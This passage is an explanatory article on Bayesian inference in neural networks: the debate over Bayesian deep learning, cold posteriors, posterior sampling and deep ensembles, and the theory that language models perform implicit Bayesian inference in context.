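# Bayesian Deep Learning and Implicit Bayesian Inference in Language Models

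## What would make a neural network or a language model Bayesian?

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data that gives each of a set of hypotheses a probability and uses Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities as data arrive. It makes predictions by averaging over all the hypotheses, weighted by probability. Machine-learning researchers have two disputes about this method. The first is about Bayesian deep learning, which applies it to the training of neural networks, the adjustable mathematical functions behind most current AI systems. Ordinary training produces one version of a network, whereas a Bayesian would average the predictions of many. Wilson (2020) defended this approach in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* against critics such as Carles Gelada and Jacob Buckman. The second dispute is about whether large language models perform Bayesian inference when they pick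 up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that they do, although nobody designed them to.

"Bayesian" means different things in the two disputes. The vocabulary is the same, though, and a coin is enough to introduce it.

### One coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with some fixed but unknown probability θ. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis about the coin. The prior is the probability that a reasoner gives to each hypothesis before seeing any flips, and a uniform prior treats every value of θ alike. Now the coin lands heads 7 times in 10. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to those flips, which is θ⁷(1 − θ)³ for any particular order of heads and tails. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the total is one. The outcome is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after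 taking the data D into account:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D) = 1320 θ⁷ (1 − θ)³

This curve peaks at θ = 0.7, the value that fits the flips best, but it is broad. It is only about 2.3 times as high at 0.7 as at 0.5, so a fair coin is still plausible.

One way to estimate the chance that the next flip lands heads is to use the best-fitting value, 0.70. The Bayesian way is to average the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is called the posterior predictive distribution.

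P(heads | D) = ∫ θ p(θ | D) dθ = 8/12 ≈ 0.667

The average is lower than the peak because the plausible values extend further below 0.7 than above it. For M heads and N tails, the same calculation gives (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one head and one tail to the count.

| Flips | Best-fitting value | Posterior predictive | Spread of the posterior (standard deviation) |
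|---|---|---|---|
| 2 heads in 2 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.19 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.70 | 0.667 | 0.13 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.70 | 0.696 | 0.05 |

After 100 flips, the best-fitting value and the average over hypotheses give nearly the same prediction, because almost all the probability is concentrated near 0.7, which is now about 3,700 times as probable as 0.5. After two flips, the predictions differ widely. The best-fitting value implies that tails will never come up, while the average gives tails a one in four chance. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses this contrast to introduce Bayesian prediction. Averaging therefore matters most when the data leave many hypotheses plausible.

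The last column of the table measures epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. More data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain even if we knew θ exactly. For example, a coin with θ = 0.7 still lands tails 30% of the time.

The average tends to be the better forecast when the prior suits the coin, but it isn't always better. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, then 0.70 was the better forecast after ten flips. Much of the argument about neural networks is about whether anyone has a suitable prior.

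### From coins to weights

A neural network uses layers of arithmetic to turn an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, into probabilities for the possible outputs y, such as "cat" or "dog". The multipliers in this arithmetic are the network's weights. Training starts from random weights, computes a loss that measures how badly the outputs match the known answers, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this many times on small batches of data is called stochastic gradient descent, and it produces a single setting of the weights.

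That setting corresponds to the estimate of 0.70 for the coin. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so the weights that minimize it are those that fit the training data best. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, which is mathematically the same as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The weights that minimize the combined loss are then at the peak of the posterior. Wilson still calls this "not at all Bayesian", because it relies on a single hypothesis. In the coin example, a uniform prior leaves the peak of the posterior at 0.70 and affects only the average, which it lowers to 0.667.

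A Bayesian would treat each setting of the weights w as a hypothesis and compute

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here p(y | x, w) is the network's prediction with weights w, and p(w | D) is the posterior probability of those weights given the training data. The integral over every possible setting of the weights gives a Bayesian model average. A network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of one fixed value each is a Bayesian neural network. Ordinary training in effect replaces the posterior with a single spike at one setting, which is harmless if the posterior is narrow, as with the hundred flips. Wilson's case depends on the claim that large networks have a broad posterior, because many settings fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions elsewhere.

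For the coin, the integral has an exact solution because there is only one unknown and the curve has a standard form. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) explains why the integral is harder for networks. The likelihood contains the whole non-linear network, so no formula solves the integral. Evaluating a grid of possible weights is also infeasible, because modern networks have millions or billions of weights, and trying just ten values for each of a million weights would take 10^1,000,000 evaluations. The posterior also has many separate peaks, so exploring carefully around one peak can miss most of the probability.

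Practitioners therefore approximate, in four main ways:

- Sampling methods, chiefly Markov chain Monte Carlo, move through the space of weights so that in the long run they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and then average the predictions of the settings visited. They are exact in the limit and very slow for large networks.
- Variational approximation picks a simple family of distributions, often independent bell curves for each weight, and finds the member closest to the posterior. It is cheap, but it tends to cover one peak and to understate the uncertainty.
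- The Laplace approximation trains the network in the ordinary way and then fits a bell curve around the result, taking its width from the curvature of the loss at that point. It also covers only one peak.
- Deep ensembles train several copies of a network from different random starting points and average their predictions. Whether this counts as Bayesian is itself in dispute.

### From weights to tasks

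A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In-context learning is the ability of such a model to learn a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. A post by the Stanford AI Lab, explaining the theory of Xie and colleagues, describes a prompt that lists news sentences, each followed by a label. If the labels are "positive" and "negative", the model labels the last sentence by sentiment, and if they are "finance" and "sports", it labels it by topic. This ability is puzzling because the model was trained only to predict the next token, not to learn from examples.

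On the Bayesian reading, the hypotheses are now tasks and the data are the examples in the prompt. Take a prompt that contains the single example "2 → 4" and then asks about 5. Doubling, squaring and adding two all fit. With equal priors and no other candidates, a Bayesian predictor would divide its probability evenly between 10, 25 and 7. A second example, "3 → 6", eliminates squaring and adding two, and all the weight moves to 10. Written out, the calculation has the same form as before, with a sum over tasks in place of the integral over weights:

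p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) p(task | prompt)

The prior would come from the training text, where some tasks appear far more often than others. Xie and colleagues call the hidden variable a latent concept, and it covers format and subject matter as well as the task itself.

The weights in this account are fixed numbers, and ordinary training may have produced them. A network can therefore have no probability distribution over its weights and still give outputs that average over tasks as Bayes' rule requires.

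### Three claims that are easily confused

A training method is Bayesian if it computes, at least roughly, a posterior over weights and averages predictions over it. A trained model's predictions match Bayes' rule if they agree with the posterior predictive distribution for some stated prior, regardless of how the model computes them. A Bayesian agent must do more than this, updating coherent beliefs by Bayes' rule and choosing actions by their expected value under those beliefs.

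Bayesian training does not guarantee Bayesian predictions. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) uses a curve-fitting problem small enough for 200 long sampling runs to give a nearly exact posterior predictive distribution. Between clusters of data points, where that distribution was wide, a standard variational approximation was extremely overconfident, and drawing more samples from it hardly helped. Monte Carlo dropout is a popular method that switches off random parts of a network at prediction time and averages the results. It was derived as approximate Bayesian inference, but Arbel and colleagues cite a proof that it gives zero probability to the true posterior predictive distribution.

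The reverse case is the prior-data fitted network, introduced by Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. They repeatedly draw a random function from a chosen prior, generate data points from it, hide some of the answers, and train a transformer (the architecture behind language models) to predict the hidden answers from the visible ones. The training is ordinary stochastic gradient descent and ends in one setting of the weights. But the average loss is lowest when the output equals the posterior predictive distribution, so reducing the loss pushes the network towards Bayes' rule. For Gaussian processes, a type of prior over curves for which the exact answer is known, the network's averages and confidence bands were almost indistinguishable from the correct ones. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a pretrained transformer with the exact Bayesian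 estimator on a harder problem, where the prior is itself uncertain, and also finds them very close.

*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) proves that the layers of a transformer with fixed weights can iteratively calculate the posterior predictive mean and variance, with an error that shrinks exponentially as layers are added. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, although the error of trained networks did fall with depth in the paper's simulations. On Sacramento house prices, the network closely matched the exact calculation except in areas with no nearby sales, where epistemic uncertainty is greatest. Some versions failed when given more examples than they had been given in training.

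A prior-data fitted network only predicts. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, also studied networks that act. They trained small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, on tasks much like the coin. Some networks predicted the next outcome. Others chose between two slot machines with unknown payout rates, drawn from a uniform prior. Playing well requires trying the less familiar machine often enough to learn about it, and the Bayes-optimal strategy for doing so is known exactly. The networks that chose between machines were trained by ordinary gradient methods to maximise reward, and they earned virtually the same reward as that strategy. The theoretical reason, given earlier by Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, is that training across many tasks from one distribution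 favours systems that behave as if they had a probabilistic model of those tasks.

Within this narrow set of tasks, the networks that play slot machines behave like Bayesian agents without Bayesian training. They output only choices, so there are no predictions to check. Mikulik and colleagues found that the networks' memories could be mapped onto the running counts of wins and losses that an optimal player needs. This is weaker evidence than the behaviour, because the memories of untrained networks could often be mapped about as well.

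By definition, a Bayesian agent updates its own prior by Bayes' rule, but that prior may differ from the one a tester has in mind. For example, two Bayesian gamblers see 7 heads in 10 flips and are offered a bet on the next flip that wins $10 on heads and loses $15 on tails. The first has a prior equivalent to having already seen 50 heads and 50 tails. This gambler gives heads a probability of 57/110, or about 0.518, and declines the bet. The second has a uniform prior, gives heads a probability of 8/12, or about 0.667, and accepts, with an expected gain of $1.67. Only the second gambler's probability matches the rule of succession, because that rule assumes a uniform prior.

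### Beliefs and actions in language models

For language models, the harder question is whether actions are consistent with beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured all the information the model had, the decision would add nothing about whether the patient had the disease. The decisions did add some information, so the stated probabilities left something out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, one of them kidney-disease screening, and tried to explain all the answers by one underlying degree of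 belief per case. This worked well for highly capable models, with predictions of unseen answers ranking pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It worked much less well for weaker models.

These results support the idea that capable models act on something like a belief. They don't show whether models update that belief by the right amount given new evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. That needs other tests, such as checking for the martingale property, which means that a model's prediction stays the same, on average, after it adds data it has generated itself.

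A smaller model's actions did not always follow from its beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, steer through a text maze with a key and a locked door. In three failures that they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway. Over 3,194 decisions, they also estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move available under the belief they decoded from the network's internal activity. The average loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before moving, even though the decoded belief became less certain. Unlike the wall collisions, these figures deserve some caution because they depend on values from a fitted model that predicted only 45 per cent of moves after reasoning, with four moves to choose from.

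## Should neural networks average over many weight settings?

The dispute over training began on Twitter in late 2019, when Carles Gelada claimed that Bayesian neural networks make no sense. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University replied and later expanded his reply into *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*. Gelada and Jacob Buckman thought most replies had missed the point, so they explained their objection at length in a blog post.

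### Wilson's case for averaging

Wilson counts a method as Bayesian only if it averages over hypotheses, and he thinks large networks need this because so many weight settings fit the training data. Researchers had found long valleys in the loss, along which the fit to the training data hardly changes but the predictions on new inputs change considerably. A network that uses only one setting tends to be overconfident, giving its top answer a much higher probability than its accuracy justifies. Wilson expects averaging to correct this. He also expects it to raise accuracy, because ordinary training discards many other settings that explain the data well.

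Wilson argued that deep ensembles are a rough version of the Bayesian average. Their success had seemed to weaken the case for Bayesian averaging, since they had beaten several methods labeled Bayesian and many researchers considered them a rival approach. If a computer can average only a few dozen settings, the most useful ones fit the data well and make different predictions elsewhere. Retraining from scratch tends to find such settings because each run usually ends in a different region. Variational samples from around a single peak make nearly the same predictions. In the curve-fitting experiment described earlier, Wilson and Izmailov found that 50 separately trained networks came closer to the near-exact answer than the variational method did.

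Critics pointed out that an ensemble gives its members equal weight, and that adding members does not make it converge on the true posterior. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, replied that the members have similar losses, so equal weights are about right. They added that Laplace and variational methods don't converge on the true posterior either, yet everyone calls those Bayesian. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, still consider deep ensembles a strong method that validly approximates the posterior only in special cases. The disagreement is partly about the goal, since Wilson and Izmailov want to match the posterior's predictions and don't need to represent the posterior itself accurately.

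The usual prior is an independent bell curve for every weight, which seems to contain hardly any knowledge about photographs. Wilson argues that the prior over functions is what matters. This is the probability of each input-output function when someone draws weights at random and puts them into a given architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so even with random weights it tends to respond similarly to a cat and to the same cat a few pixels to the left. Wilson and Izmailov cite an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A simple classifier got 54 per cent right from the raw pixels, and 71 per cent when an untrained convolutional network had processed the pixels first.

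### Gelada and Buckman's objection

Gelada and Buckman accept Bayesian reasoning in general, but they object that nobody knows the right prior over functions and that the resulting uncertainty estimates can be no better than the prior.

The derivation is short. Suppose that the labels contain no errors and that f* is the true function from photographs to labels. Let g be a function that agrees with f* on every training example and is wrong on some other photographs. Networks can represent functions like g, because experimenters have trained them to fit even random labels perfectly. Both functions give the training data D a probability of one, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them where they started:

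q(f* | D) / q(g | D) = q(f*) / q(g)

Here q is the prior the researcher chose. If it gives the two functions similar probabilities, so does the posterior. More data won't help, because there is always another g that fits the larger training set and fails elsewhere. In an extreme case, the prior gives equal probability to every way of labelling a million photographs "cat" or "dog". After 999,999 correct labels, the probability that the last photograph shows a cat is still one half.

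Gelada and Buckman call such priors generalization-agnostic, and they suspected that real networks have them. A bell-curve prior gives similar density to nearby weights, and training moves the weights only slightly from their starting point, whether the labels are right or scrambled. Good and bad solutions should therefore have similar prior probability. They labelled this part of the post "pure speculation", and they say a later version has the same content.

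The speculation is incomplete because the prior probability of a function depends on the total volume of weight settings that produce it, and two neighbouring settings can belong to functions with very different volumes. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* describes results that suggest but do not prove that simple functions fill most of the space of weights. If so, the prior strongly favours simple functions.

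Gelada and Buckman also had to explain why Bayesian neural networks work at all. They suggested that the approximations may be so poor that they miss a useless posterior and produce something better. If so, a more exact posterior should predict worse, which can be tested.

Wilson and Izmailov addressed the point about random labels in 2020, without citing the blog post. They distinguish the functions a model can represent from the functions it makes probable. A model that can fit random labels can still give more probability to functions that capture real patterns. A Gaussian process with a known preference for smooth functions also fitted CIFAR-10 with random labels perfectly, and scored 10.4 per cent on new photographs, which is chance. Trained on the true labels, the same model scored 54.3 per cent.

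Their other experiment bears directly on the derivation. They estimated the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the prior gives to a whole set of labels before any training. It fell as they scrambled more of the labels, both for a Gaussian process and for a Bayesian neural network. To see why this matters, let T be the true labels of some further photographs and S a scrambled version of them. Then

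p(T | D) / p(S | D) = p(D, T) / p(D, S)

With the extreme cat-and-dog prior, the ratio on the right would be exactly one. Wilson and Izmailov's estimates imply that it is above one for real networks, so a network trained on D should favour the true labels over the scrambled ones. The estimates are rough because, for the neural network, they rely on a Laplace approximation. They also show only that the prior favours the true labels, whereas good uncertainty estimates require it to favour them by the right amount. Gelada and Buckman had asked for evidence of that.

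### Cold posteriors

About a month after Wilson's note, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported another problem for Bayesian deep learning in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled from the posteriors of two networks, one that classified CIFAR-10 photographs and one that judged whether film reviews were favourable. In both cases, the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way.

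They then sharpened the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1, and any lower value gives a cold posterior. For the coin that landed heads 7 times in 10, with a uniform prior, a temperature of 1/10 produces the same posterior that 70 heads in 100 flips would give.

This overcounting of the evidence helped. On photographs, accuracy improved markedly once T fell below 1/10, and at T = 1/10,000 the average still beat both the true posterior and the single network. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had been using temperatures below 1 for years, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1, and they questioned the use of approximating the true posterior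 more accurately if it performs poorly.

Averaging itself performed well in these experiments, as Wilson and Izmailov stressed. They also defended the cooling. Every model is wrong in some respects, so they would be surprised if T = 1 were ever exactly the best choice, and they think a statistician who knows this should adjust for it. On this view, a cold posterior may express a Bayesian's real beliefs better than the textbook one. This defense supports averaging but somewhat weakens the rest of the theory, because Bayes' rule is supposed to determine how far the evidence should shift a belief, and tuning the temperature on held-out data settles that by trial and error.

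### Sampling the posterior at great expense

Wenzel and colleagues had used a fast sampler that works from small batches of data and may have misrepresented the posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, including Wilson, instead used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the posterior surface, and computed every step from the full dataset. One sample for CIFAR-10 took about an hour on 512 of Google's specialised chips. The whole run needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 passes for an ordinary network. They used the method to study the posterior and say it is impractical for most real uses.

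| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Same top answer as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Variational approximation | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (one run against two others) |

On ordinary test photographs, the posterior at T = 1 beat the deep ensemble and easily beat the single network. This counts against Gelada and Buckman's guess that the true posterior is useless. The last column supports Wilson's view of ensembles, because they matched the sampler's answers more often than the variational method did. However, all the methods were trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding flipped or shifted copies of the training photographs. Augmentation improves ordinary training a lot, so the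 accuracy figures don't show that sampling beats ordinary training with augmentation.

To the researchers' surprise, the carefully sampled posterior did no better than a single network on photographs corrupted by blur, noise and other damage, and much worse than an ensemble. This could happen if, for example, a corner pixel is black in every training photograph. The weights attached to it never affect the training predictions, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and the sampler leaves them at random values. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes them to zero. When noise brightens the pixel in a new photograph, the random weights can disturb the prediction, while weights of zero have no effect. Wilson and Izmailov conceded in 2021 that a closer approximation to the Bayesian average can make predictions worse when the new data differ somewhat from the training data.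 Yet researchers often recommend Bayesian methods for this situation.

Lucius Bushnaq, in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, doubts that the sampler used by Izmailov and colleagues covered the posterior properly. They ran three separate chains of samples and checked whether each chain showed as much variety as all three together. About 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed this test, but some of the weights failed it badly. Bushnaq argues that the result for the weights is the one that matters, because simple functions occupy large basins in the space of weights and a correct sampler would spend most of its time there. Chains that move too readily between basins would give too much influence to the small ones, whose functions generalise poorly.

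The averages above mostly contradict Bushnaq's starting point, that the sampled networks generalise worse than ordinary ones. They did worse only on corrupted photographs, by about 0.1 points, which is well within the variation between runs. On ordinary photographs they scored six points higher. The technical doubt still stands, because Izmailov and colleagues reported that the chains did not mix perfectly across the weights, and acknowledged that a sampler can always miss a region that holds most of the probability. If that happened here, the results are weaker evidence about the true posterior, including whether Gelada and Buckman were wrong about it.

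### Why would a colder posterior predict better?

Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of the cold posterior effect. On film reviews they tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on photographs with data augmentation switched off, the effect disappeared. They argue that the flipped and shifted copies that augmentation adds give the network extra information which the standard likelihood does not count properly, and that cooling the posterior makes up for this.

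Augmentation is unlikely to fully explain the effect, because Wenzel and colleagues had also seen it on film reviews, which involve no image augmentation. The later experiment on reviews used a different sampler and a narrower prior, so it doesn't isolate the cause.

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributed the cold posterior effect to the likelihood. Benchmark curators tend to keep images whose labels are clear, so each label is stronger evidence than the usual likelihood assumes, and a cold posterior corrects for this. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), this curation explains only part of the effect, and researchers have struggled to identify the conditions that produce it.

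A poorly chosen prior may also contribute to the cold posterior effect. When Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from the prior, T = 1 performed best, as theory requires. This suggests a mismatch between the model and real data, though the mismatch could be in the prior or the likelihood. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) measured the weights of ordinarily trained networks and designed priors to resemble them. These priors improved performance on several image datasets. The cold posterior effect shrank in smaller models but grew in larger ones, which is hard to explain if a bad prior is the only cause.

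Sommer and Rügamer (2026) attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and consider the simple bell-curve prior adequate. The role of augmentation is now the least disputed part, but it is less clear how much of the rest is due to the prior. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explores whether a better prior could make cooling unnecessary, and *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) still lists designing suitable priors and likelihoods among the obstacles to the whole approach. Wilson and Izmailov pointed out that cooling the likelihood gives exactly the posterior that a different likelihood would give at T = 1, so one can describe the same posterior as a departure from Bayes' rule or as Bayes' rule applied to another model.

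### What averaging costs in 2026

Most practical work still relies on approximations that need little computation, and Pituk and colleagues (2025) found that common ones fail to update consistently. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in batches. A method without that consistency may still predict well on a fixed test but is a poor basis for a system that has to keep learning.

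Sommer and Rügamer want the field to return to sampling, and they argue that its reputation for slowness is outdated. If ordinary training first finds a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training did, while older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. They collected results from recent studies to show that sampling now works on networks of moderate size. In this selection from their table, loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so lower is better.

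| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, photographs | 11.2 million | Accuracy | 0.90 (deep ensemble) | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 22 million | Accuracy | 0.77 (deep ensemble) | 0.77 |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 22 million | Loss | 0.99 (deep ensemble) | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, photographs | 73 million | Loss | 0.56 (average of weights from one training run) | 0.31 |
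| Llama 3, a language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | 0.80 (one network) | 0.95 |
| Llama 3, a language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Loss on English | 4.20 (one network) | 4.40 |

Sampling barely changed the accuracy of the image classifiers. The gains are in the probabilities, as one would expect from Wilson's argument about overconfidence. Sommer and Rügamer chose the studies as examples, and the first two networks come from Sommer's own work, so the table shows what is possible more than what is typical.

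The Llama 3 result is mixed. A detection score of 0.95 means that, given one familiar and one unfamiliar input, the model is more uncertain about the unfamiliar one 95 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement on 0.80, but the model also became worse at predicting English. If the loss is measured in nats, as is usual, a rise of 0.20 means that the model gives the correct next token about 18 per cent less probability on (geometric) average. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an undetected unfamiliar input would do.

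Prediction is now the computationally demanding part, because averaging means running the network once for every stored sample. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can be up to 1,000 times as demanding as running one ordinary network, even with the work spread over several processors. They hope to compress large collections of samples into a few informative ones, which they describe as a main task for future research.

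They also respond to the objection that nobody could store many copies of a model like GPT-5. They reply that any organisation able to train one could also afford the storage, and that everyone else couldn't train such a model with or without Bayesian methods. This seems right about storage, but it doesn't address the problem of running many copies for every user, which by their own account is the main bottleneck.

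They are more cautious about averaging for language models. Open-ended writing has many acceptable continuations, and a model can be quite certain about that range, so they call the exact benefits for such writing unclear. They see a stronger case for averaging when a language model chooses among fixed options, as in medical triage. For such uses they suggest sampling a small part of the network and fixing the rest. In the Llama 3 experiment, about 97 per cent of the weights stayed fixed, so the average ignored any uncertainty about them.

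## Why might training on text produce Bayesian inference from a prompt?

The reason to expect Bayesian predictions from a language model is a short piece of mathematics about the loss that its training reduces.

### The predictor with the lowest loss

A simple example is a network trained to predict coin flips. Each training record comes from a new coin whose probability of heads, θ, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network has to predict the next flip without being given θ. Among records that begin with 7 heads in 10 flips, the next flip is heads two-thirds of the time, which is the posterior predictive probability under the uniform prior. A network that gives heads a probability of 2/3 on those records has an average loss of 0.6365, compared with 0.6391 if it uses the best-fitting θ of 0.70. Training therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer, although only weakly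 in this case.

The general argument works the same way. Let c be the text so far, y the next token, p the true probabilities in the training text and q the model's prediction. For a given c, the average loss is

−Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the randomness that no predictor can remove. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. The best possible prediction is therefore p(y | c). Suppose that every document was produced by choosing a latent concept θ at random and then generating text that depends on θ. By the rules of probability, p(y | c) is then the earlier sum over tasks, with concepts in place of tasks. This is the posterior predictive distribution, with the frequencies of the concepts in the training text as the prior. Researchers call the result amortised inference because, as *From Approximation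 to Emergence* (2026) explains, the model learns the computationally demanding inference rule once, in training, and reuses it on every prompt.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give a version of this proof and point out that it does not depend on the architecture. Even an impossibly large lookup table would make Bayesian predictions if it fitted the text perfectly. The proof shows which predictor is best, but not whether a real network gets close to it. It is especially uninformative about prompts unlike the training text, because errors on text that almost never occurs hardly affect the loss.

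### Prompts that look nothing like documents

Prompts with worked examples are unusual text. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a prompt that gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein (German) and Mahatma Gandhi (Indian), then ends with "Marie Curie was". The right continuation is "Polish". Short biographies in the training text usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so the model can recognise the pattern. But biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps are improbable under every concept, and they may be less improbable under a wrong one.

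To analyse the problem, Xie and colleagues assume that each document comes from a hidden Markov model. This is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step, with the next state and the token depending only on the current state. The concept sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Let θ* be the concept behind the prompt and θ a rival. After n examples,

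p(θ | prompt) / p(θ* | prompt) = [p(θ) / p(θ*)] × exp(n r)

where r is the average, per example, of the logarithm of how much more probable the rival makes the text than the true concept does. If r settles at a negative number, the rival's share of the posterior shrinks exponentially.

Whether r is negative depends on a contest between signal and noise, which Xie and colleagues express as a distinguishability condition:

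Σ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up how far the rival's predictions are from the true ones over the tokens of one example. The right side bounds the error caused by the unnatural start of each example and by the delimiter between examples, such as a line break. The main theorem is that if every rival satisfies this condition, the model's most probable answer converges to the best possible answer as the number of examples grows.

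The mismatch caused by jumps between examples can outweigh the evidence in the examples if it is large enough. Suppose two concepts are equally likely at first, and the true one gives each example a probability of 0.5 while the rival gives it 0.25. Without any mismatch, ten examples would reduce the rival's probability to about 0.1 per cent. If the jumps favour the rival by a factor of 1.5 each time, the odds on the rival are multiplied by 0.25 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 0.75 per example, and its posterior probability after ten examples is about 5 per cent. With a factor of 2.5, the multiplier is 1.25 and the rival rises to about 90 per cent, so more examples make the model more confident in the wrong concept. Longer examples can fix this. If each one carried twice as much evidence against the rival and the mismatch stayed at 2.5, the rival would fall to 0.9 per cent.

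The theorem needs strong assumptions. The model must fit the training distribution exactly, the true concept must be among those in the training text, and no delimiter may be much more typical of one concept than of another. The theorem also covers only the top answer as the number of examples goes to infinity, so it doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities after five examples. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) rightly cautions that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

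### The synthetic experiment

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on artificial text in which they controlled the concepts. They generated 1,000 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens, from a mixture of five hidden Markov models. They trained transformers of three sizes and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, then prompted them with up to 64 examples. The table shows results for 64 examples of ten tokens each.

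| Model | Loss on held-out text (50-token vocabulary) | Accuracy (50-token vocabulary) | Accuracy (150-token vocabulary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% | 99.2% |

Several results fit the theory. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, and also when its transitions were random, so training on every possible pair of tokens was not enough. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts, a case the theorem's assumptions exclude.

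The theory cannot explain the differences between architectures, since it assumes a perfect fit and all models that fit perfectly make the same predictions. Xie and colleagues emphasise that a 16-layer transformer did better than a 12-layer one with the same loss, but at the smallest vocabulary the margins of error overlap. The LSTM is stronger evidence that two models can predict ordinary documents about equally well and handle prompts very differently. It had a slightly higher loss than the larger transformers and a quarter to a third of their parameters, but was 11 points more accurate than the best of them.

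The order of the examples mattered too. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the same four examples on the smallest transformer, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points. Some variation is consistent with Bayes' rule, because reordering the examples changes the improbable jumps between them, but the theorem doesn't predict how much. In some settings, a prompt with no examples worked better than one with a few. Xie and colleagues suspect that the odd format lowers accuracy until there are enough examples to compensate.

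### Examples with random labels

Randomizing the labels on a prompt's examples lowered real language models' scores only slightly, which seemed at first to show that the models learn nothing from the examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six models 16 labelled examples per prompt, then replaced the labels with random ones from the same set. On 26 datasets, scores fell by 0 to 5 points and were still usually well above those with no examples. Other changes lowered scores more, often by 3 to 16 points when unrelated text replaced the example sentences, and by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the labels under the standard way of querying the models.

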